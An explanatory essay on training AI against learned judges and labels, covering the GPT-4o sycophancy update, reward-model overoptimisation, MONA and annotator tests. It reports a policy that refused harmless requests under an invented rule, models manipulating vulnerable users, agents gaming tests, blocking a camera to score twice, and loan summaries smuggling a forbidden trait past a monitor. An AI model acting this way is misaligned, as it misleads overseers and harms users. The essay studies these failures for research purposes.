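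But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because Black patients had more trouble getting care or trusted doctors less. If Y is cost and Z is need that doesn't lead to spending, Black patients had higher Z at the same Y. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias. The number of conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, but blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

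To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients near the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

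| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, so the usual accuracy checks would not have ruled any of them out. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

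### Code that passes its tests

The automated tests that usually supply labels for coding agents miss much of what maintainers want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults and one got the main function wrong. METR roughly estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to fix, while the tasks took the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

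Apart from errors in the main function, faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. Four passing patches are weak evidence, but selecting for test results seems to have little effect, good or bad, on the rest of the work.

In the larger study from 2026, METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, after adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change rather than any valid solution. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

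Test results would still rank the agents correctly if every agent lost the same number of points, but GPT-5 lost more to poor code quality than Anthropic's models did. The progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also mostly in code quality, so a judge trained on test results would have missed much of it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may be different for newer ones. The problem also extends beyond maintainers' opinions, since the OpenHands critic trained only on benchmark runs predicted real outcomes no better than guessing.

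### Hearts from users

A company with many users can record their reactions instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a judge on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

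Across ten versions of the chatbot, the judge's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, though averages are easier to predict than the reaction to a single reply. The researchers then trained new versions against this judge together with two comparison-trained reward models, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). They varied only the judge's weight, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

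| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts, as the judge predicted. But people often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The judge also tended to give low scores to valid refusals.

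The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, but training for warmth can also make a model less accurate, even when nobody intends it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

The size of such side effects varies a lot. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then used a prompted model to check their output for harmful content. The measured harms rose in nine of ten comparisons. The paper reports relative increases, which can make small changes look large. For one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches across 1,024 products. The other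 model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a more serious change, while the first model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions. The participants chose the trained model's descriptions 56% of the time, so the gain in Y was real, as it was with Meta's hearts.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might see almost nothing wrong.

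### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

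The checks before release had the same weakness. Automated evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is the company's own early assessment. It gives no figures, and the company made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the company did trust a recorded reaction over a judgement that turned out to be better.

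### Can human raters supply what the label omits?

The testers' unease is an argument for human ratings, since a reward model trained on such reactions could learn part of Z without anyone defining it.

The trouble is that raters also reward things that the evaluator doesn't want. One can write a rater's verdict as

V = Y + cZ + B

where c is the share of Z that the rater notices and B is the effect of everything irrelevant or unwelcome, such as flattery. Suppose a rater notices half of the maintenance costs. Patch A then gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and patch B gets 12 − 4 = 8, so the rater picks the right one. If patch B comes with a flattering explanation that adds 3 to its score, it gets 11 and wins. A rater is more useful than the label only when noticing Z helps more than B harms.

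B can be large in conversations about personal matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In an experiment, participants talked with a model about a real conflict in their lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but trusted the model more. Ratings from these participants would probably have favoured the sycophantic model.

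People do not always correct a bad label when they have the chance. Doctors in the health-care study saw additional information about each patient they were asked to consider. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other practical matters also affected who joined, so the doctors may be only partly responsible for the shortfall.

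It matters who does the rating and what the evaluator asks them. GPT-4o's expert testers knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and spent a long time with it, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up may just be pleased with the response.

### Recording more than one outcome

If a label leaves out something measurable, the developer can add it. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the health-care algorithm to change the label from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. On the maker's data for 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the new label, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The model's inputs and training method stayed the same.

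Adding a label doesn't always help, because it reduces the influence of the others. Adding hearts made Meta's chatbot less helpful, and adding thumbs ratings seems to have weakened a better signal at OpenAI. Han and colleagues dealt with this by trying several weights for hearts. They preferred 0.1, which gained hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness and didn't lead the chatbot to repeat its goodbyes.

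### Setting a minimum

In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a chatbot's full answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a cheerful goodbye scores 0.5 and 0.95. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the goodbye ranks higher, with 0.635 to the answer's 0.62. A constraint that rejects any reply below 0.7 for helpfulness would leave only the answer.

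Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind as a remedy for the needless goodbyes, but didn't test it. It would work only if an out-of-place goodbye lowered the helpfulness score. The theorem about wrong weights gives a more general reason to use constraints, because if constraints remove every disastrous option, no choice of weights can lead to one.

OpenAI adopted a looser constraint for its releases. It said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. The expert testers' judgement, previously one consideration among several, can now be enough to stop a launch.

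### Tests combined with written criteria

For coding agents, developers can keep the tests and use written criteria to compare the patches that pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this at Xiaomi in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. Their agent makes 16 attempts at each task. A second model inspects the project and all the attempts, runs checks where needed, and ranks those that passed the tests. The criteria are whether the approach suits the problem, how precise and small the change is, whether it has side effects and whether it follows the project's conventions.

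The ranking then changes how strongly training reinforces each success. If four of the 16 attempts pass, each would normally get a credit of 0.75 (1 minus the pass rate). Suppose the ranking multiplies these credits by 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. The method then scales the results up to 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.38, so that they still add up to 3. Failed attempts get no credit for tidy code, so the tests act as a constraint.

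Without the restored total, penalties for failure outweighed rewards for success, and the agent's attempts became much longer. Its pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, fell from 56.5% to 48.8% within two training steps, then partly recovered.

After 28 steps, the pass rate was 62.2% with the full method and 50.2% with training on tests alone. This gap exaggerates the benefit, because the tests-only run was deteriorating and had scored 58.5% eight steps earlier. The full method later peaked at 63.4%. Claude Opus 5 rated the quality of both agents' patches on 30 tasks without knowing which method had produced which patch. The average score was 4.03 for the full method and 3.70 for tests alone. Claude used the same five criteria as the training, so the scores show that the agent learned those criteria. Whether maintainers would accept more of its patches is still unknown.

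Written criteria can also reproduce the label they are meant to correct. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses agent-written criteria that resemble the checklists of Raghavendra and colleagues and include checks for weakened tests and unrelated changes. It refines the instructions for writing these criteria by using test results as feedback. This removes useless criteria with little effort, but it could also discourage good criteria about things that tests don't measure.

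Criteria for conversation are also difficult to set because the same behaviour can be good or bad. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, examined replies to people asking for moral advice. Replies that standard criteria classed as more sycophantic also tended to be more receptive, and psychologists have found that receptiveness helps people talk across disagreements. A company that penalised every sign of validation might therefore make its assistant worse at helping people who disagree.

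## What happens when an AI is trained against a learned judge?

Better labels and criteria can make a judge more accurate about the behaviour in its data, but training a policy against the judge changes that behaviour. When a judge scores a fixed policy, its mistakes about rare behaviour matter little. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly only because the judge is wrong.

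A judge's rare error can quickly become common in the trained model's replies. In the idealised formula for RLHF, training multiplies the probability of a reply with score r by e^r, or by e^(2r) if the training is stronger, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's patches come with a false assurance that the agent has tested everything, and the judge scores these patches 3 points higher than the others, which all get the same score. A test on patches from before training would find the judge wrong about one patch in a hundred. After the weaker training, 17% of patches contain the false assurance, and after the stronger training, 80% do.

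### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this effect. Paying people to rate enough replies would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning to get replies that the smaller models scored higher. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern the researchers call overoptimisation.

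Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's replies have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The average gold score R, which starts at 0, follows

- best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the judge's mistakes reduce the improvement.

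Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N selection. Choosing among eight attempts gives d = 1.1 and a gain of 0.80. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 attempts. With 22,000 attempts, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. With these values, overoptimisation is a small risk for a user who picks the best of eight attempts, but a larger one for a developer who optimises much harder. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

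Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It didn't improve quality at any given distance from that policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer replies may be better within the range that raters compared, and a reward model trained on those comparisons may keep giving longer replies higher scores even when they are far too long. Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, then on average half of any increase in the score is real, so the noise makes gains smaller than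 they look but doesn't reverse them.

Collecting new comparisons during training helps with this problem. If the developer divides training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model for each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same.

The amount of data also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in quality can't exceed

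σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), optimising harder can't raise this limit without more comparisons. Extra comparisons help slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit that the data sets on the gain by only 37%.

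In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the best gain grew in line with √log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well. They selected and reweighted existing replies without training a policy, so their law still needs to be tested in policy training, where overoptimisation matters most.

### Agreement on fixed data is a poor guide

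Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of examples. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agreement predicts what happens in training. Their gold judge, the language model gpt-oss-120b, marked replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks, some of which gave a mark immediately while others reasoned in writing first. They then trained three small language models against these judges.

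The table shows how closely five of the judges agreed with the gold judge before the policies were trained, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also shows how the gold judge scored the trained policies.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, marks immediately | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, marks immediately using the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low by the end |
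| 8B, reasons in writing, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasons in writing, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons in writing, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement got low marks, while those trained against the judge with the lowest agreement got high marks. Every judge's scores for the policies trained against it rose close to the maximum, so those scores didn't show which policies would get low marks either.

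A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained against the 4B judge earned high marks by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and adding a statement praising its own refusal. The researchers read 100 of its replies and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge still gave these replies high marks after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter the strategy.

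The same trick also worked on GPT-4.1. As the judge of a public creative writing benchmark, it preferred the policy's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked this small model above Gemini 2.5. The smaller judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by learning from its reasoning, which would explain why training against them also produced replies that fooled the gold judge. This is a problem for any experiment that uses a stronger model to measure true quality, including that of Gao and colleagues. In this case, people discovered the failure by reading the replies.

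Judges that see too little of the context are especially easy to exploit. In *Echo-N1* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a companion chatbot to sound human. When they used a prompted model as the judge, the reward kept rising while the replies turned strange. When they used a judge trained to recognise human writing from single replies, without the conversation, the chatbot's replies sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said. They added the conversation to the judge's training data and kept the strange replies as test cases for other judges.

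### Go programs and unfamiliar positions

Most of these judges learned from another model's judgements, so accurate outcome labels might prevent the problem. Go is a good test because the recorded winner is always correct. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, has a neural network that learned to predict the winner by training on games the program played against itself. The network also suggests moves, and the program uses both outputs to search through possible continuations.

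In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first opponent won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another opponent, which learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, 95.7% when KataGo's search used 4,096 steps per move, and 72% when it used ten million. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

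The opponent loses to amateurs, so it must have found a specific weakness in KataGo. The network's predictions of the winner were probably wrong, since a search of that size should have avoided the loss if they had been accurate. Such positions rarely arise in games between two strong players, so KataGo's training data would have contained few of them.

KataGo's developer later added positions from the attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added more positions, another attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

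An AI trained against a learned judge may find such weaknesses without an opponent. If the judge overrates some unfamiliar kind of behaviour and the AI happens to try it, training makes the AI do it more often.

### Rewarding each step by approval

More data and better judges help only with mistakes that somebody can find. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes changing how training uses the reward, so that it is less likely to produce plans that nobody understands. The method targets reward hacking that needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the full reward alone. That includes blocking a camera in order to score twice, but not a single flattering reply, which is only one action.

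Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a at step i that maximises the reward for that step plus expected later rewards:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j

Here s is the situation, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look far ahead, so the agent can still learn long plans. But training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time, and an overseer who sees no point in it won't approve.

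Theorem 3.1 expresses this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling it. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, an action affects all later situations and rewards, and all those rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on both the situations and the rewards. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the same step count for an action, so the agent has a control incentive on those two rewards and the situation at that step, but on nothing later.

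The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, and it may stumble on a hack that spans several steps. Each step must also be small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

### The three environments

In the first environment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. The researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it used a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

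In the second environment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its own summary, which was supposed to leave out a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision. A monitor penalised any mention of the characteristic, but the correct answers in the training data were biased, so using it earned more reward. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed the characteristic in a way the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only that characteristic in the applications, the ordinary agent's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA agent's results hardly changed.

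The third was Camera Dropbox, the simulated world in which an agent can block a camera with a box. The agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and the run ends when the camera sees a box go in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but the agent can push in both if it first uses one to block the camera. The researchers calculated approval from the expected future reward of an agent that behaved as intended. With this approval, MONA produced the intended behaviour. Hacking became more common as they increased the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that training takes into account.

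In a further experiment, training with MONA made an agent that had always hacked behave as intended. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

This safety can mean losing good strategies that an overseer doesn't recognise. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems that use strategies people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could probably still notice and correct those systems' hacks.

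### Six ways to set approval

An overseer could try to improve its approval signal by checking what an action leads to. In the loan environment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. Although the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later decisions, hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden information.

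Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. They list six ways to set approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Gives no credit for good actions that the overseer doesn't understand |
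| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may expect a hack to pay off without pointing out that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward earned | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator and judges the consequences | Gives almost the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks that don't work in the simulator |
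| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the best choice. The failed loan experiment is an example of finishing the task to see what reward it earns, with a frozen model in place of the overseer.

### Where an outcome-trained judge fits

An outcome-trained judge seems closest to the more powerful predictor. If the developer freezes it before training the agent, it scores each action without data on that action's consequences, so it meets the main requirement for approval. But it was trained on the consequences of earlier actions, some of which may have been hacks.

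Suppose a judge for Camera Dropbox is trained on the scores of earlier agents. In its data, runs in which the agent blocked the camera went on to earn 1.8 points on average, while runs in which it pushed a box straight towards the hole earned 0.9. The judge predicts these scores accurately, so it gives blocking the camera twice the approval. An agent trained with MONA then learns to block the camera because doing so earns immediate approval. Ignoring later rewards doesn't prevent this, because the judge's predictions already include them.

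According to a theorem that Farquhar and colleagues present as an advantage of MONA, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much recorded reward as an expert policy if approval equals the future reward that the expert would earn. This makes the danger clearer, because the proof doesn't require the expert to behave well. If the judge has learned the value of a policy that earns nearly 2 points by hacking, the new agent will also earn nearly 2, which it can't do in Camera Dropbox without hacking.

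How the judge scores a hack therefore depends heavily on its training data. If earlier agents never blocked the camera, the data contain no evidence that blocking is rewarded, although the judge might still extrapolate badly. If someone inspected each run and labelled the hacks as failures, an accurate judge would give blocking a low score.

Retraining the judge regularly can undo the protection. If the developer repeatedly fits the judge to the newest agent's recorded rewards and then trains the agent against the new judge, this becomes policy iteration, a form of ordinary reinforcement learning. A hack that one agent finds by accident can then earn approval for the next agent. This makes it harder to rely on regular retraining, which is otherwise a good remedy for overoptimisation.

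### A first test of learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval with a learned judge. The judge consisted of two simple classifiers trained on situations and actions sampled from recorded runs. One predicted the probability that the run would show the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would show hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. For example, an action with a predicted 60% chance of intended behaviour and a predicted 10% chance of hacking would receive an approval of 0.5.

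| Result | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent trained with learned approval never hacked, but it did what the researchers wanted in only about one run in eight.

This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from the original researchers' runs, which lasted about a million training steps. The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps and was the best of several short trials, most of which Heath ran only once. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes more skill than pushing in one box, so an agent that usually fails at the simpler task may be too weak to hack. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may also have been too poor to teach the agent much.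 It would be useful to compare this agent with one given ordinary training for 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, we could learn almost nothing about learned approval from the 0%.

A further limitation is that the second classifier has to be trained on runs labelled by whether they contained a hack. Those labels are easy to produce in a small simulated world, where a program can count the boxes. But MONA is most valuable when an overseer can't recognise hacking, and a developer who can recognise it in past runs could also penalise it directly. The experiment shows how to build an outcome-trained judge for approval, but doesn't establish whether it would work on hacks that are missing from the labels.

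### Approval before or after the results

Hindsight feedback, in which raters learn what an AI's advice led to before they judge it, shares the danger of rewarding actions by their results. Farquhar and colleagues object that it invites hacking over several steps, and give the failed loan experiment as an example. They also note that Liang and colleagues aimed the method at sycophancy, which takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of results and use other methods to help overseers recognise individual bad steps.

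Hindsight can help because an overseer may not recognise a bad step when it happens. A customer who believes a false claim about a television will approve of the assistant that made it, and MONA would reinforce the claim. To avoid this, MONA needs an overseer who can already tell that the claim is false. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on hindsight ratings produced a more useful shopping assistant.

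Whether to judge an AI by its results or by approval given beforehand depends on the task. A shopping assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, and the customer can check, so the result is good evidence about the advice. But a coding agent that writes its own tests can change how good its results look, so it seems safer to ask someone to approve the tests before the agent writes the program, without considering how many of them the program later passes.

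Even the shopping case isn't entirely safe. Of the six methods, hindsight simulation most resembles letting the overseer finish the task in a simulator, because the simulated customer decides what to buy and then learns how it turned out. The risk of that method is that the agent steers the overseer, and the assistant did something similar when it sold the $950 dishwasher without mentioning the cheaper one.

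A developer could also use results to correct the overseer instead of rewarding the agent. If customers keep returning televisions that the overseer approved, the overseer can learn to check the product data before approving another. The results still influence training, but only through a reason that the overseer understands. A judge trained on the same returns would learn which recommendations lead to fewer returns, whether customers keep the televisions because they are suitable or because the agent has talked them out of complaining.

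## How can one test whether a learned judge may replace human raters?

A developer who wants to replace human raters with a learned judge has to compare the judge's verdicts with some reference, and the result depends heavily on which one. For the calendar patches, the developer could use raters' verdicts, recorded outcomes such as merges, or audits, which are slow and expensive checks that come closer to the evaluator's aim. For example, an engineer might audit a patch by installing it, setting the computer's date to late autumn and reading the hour on the screen. Auditing every patch would cost too much, but a few hundred audits may be enough to test a judge.

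Comparing a judge with human raters can show whether it could stand in for one of them, but not whether it is better than they are, because every disagreement counts against the judge, even when the raters are wrong. Suppose the raters are wrong on 20 of 100 patches, and the judge disagrees with them on 20. If these are the same 20 patches, the judge is right on all 100. If the judge disagrees only where the raters are right, it is right on 60. Agreement is 80% in both cases, and a judge that copied all the raters' verdicts, including their mistakes, would reach 100%.

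Testing against recorded outcomes has a similar limitation. The health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs did well when tested on costs, but that test couldn't reveal its bias. An audit is also the fairest way to compare an outcome-trained judge with human raters, because testing against merges favours the judge and testing against ratings favours the raters.

A learned judge's rating of a letter of condolence may have nothing to be compared with except other people's opinions. In that case, the raters' agreement with one another provides a reference level. The grading model in *GDPval* agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. These figures don't establish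 how close a judge must come to the reference level, or how many cases are needed to be sure that it does.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a pass-fail test for a judge. The test needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

The developer first sets one rater aside, say Ana. For each patch, the developer works out what share of the other raters gave the same verdict as Ana, and what share gave the same verdict as the judge. Let ρ_J be the fraction of patches on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, and ρ_A the fraction on which Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both. The judge beats Ana if the data show, with statistical significance, that

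ρ_J > ρ_A − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are casual online workers. The developer repeats this for each rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose Ana and the judge tie on 65 of 100 patches, the judge does better on 20 and Ana does better on 15. Then ρ_J is 0.85 and ρ_A is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge clears the threshold by 0.20, or more than three standard errors. Without an allowance its lead is 0.05, less than one standard error, so it doesn't beat her.

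The result can therefore depend on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four language models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. At the recommended values, none of the six models they tested passed on MT-Bench, the set of conversations from the 2023 study of GPT-4, when simply asked for a verdict. This doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts, because each expert had rated only about 82 comparisons, which is little evidence for a demanding test. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time.

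Unbalanced labels can also let a useless judge pass the test. In one set of news summaries, experts gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. A judge that always gave the top mark would tie with each expert on most summaries and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to cases with rarer marks.

They also prove that a judge which always returns the majority verdict gets the highest possible score on their test, so a judge loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong. If true answers are available, the developer can compare the judge and the raters with those instead, and set the allowance to zero. The test then counts how many people the judge outperforms. For example, if three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, a judge that scores 70 beats their average of 60 but outperforms only one of them.

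### Testing without a fixed group of raters

The original test requires the same raters to label every case, which seldom happens when a company collects a few judgements from each of thousands of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each case and measures agreement across all the cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the cases, and the judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of them. For instance, if agreement among people is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement must stay above 0.56 when the judge's label is included.

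Across 20 datasets and 18 language models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the standard prompt. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, 95 passed, although trying several prompts on the same cases also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Success depended mainly on the task. Every model passed at classifying opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one in three of their labels with a model's lowered it to at most 0.61.

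One dataset of small photographs came with true labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked out accurate judges. People were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks where people rarely make mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. If both prefer tidy headings to correct facts, adding the judge makes the group agree more.

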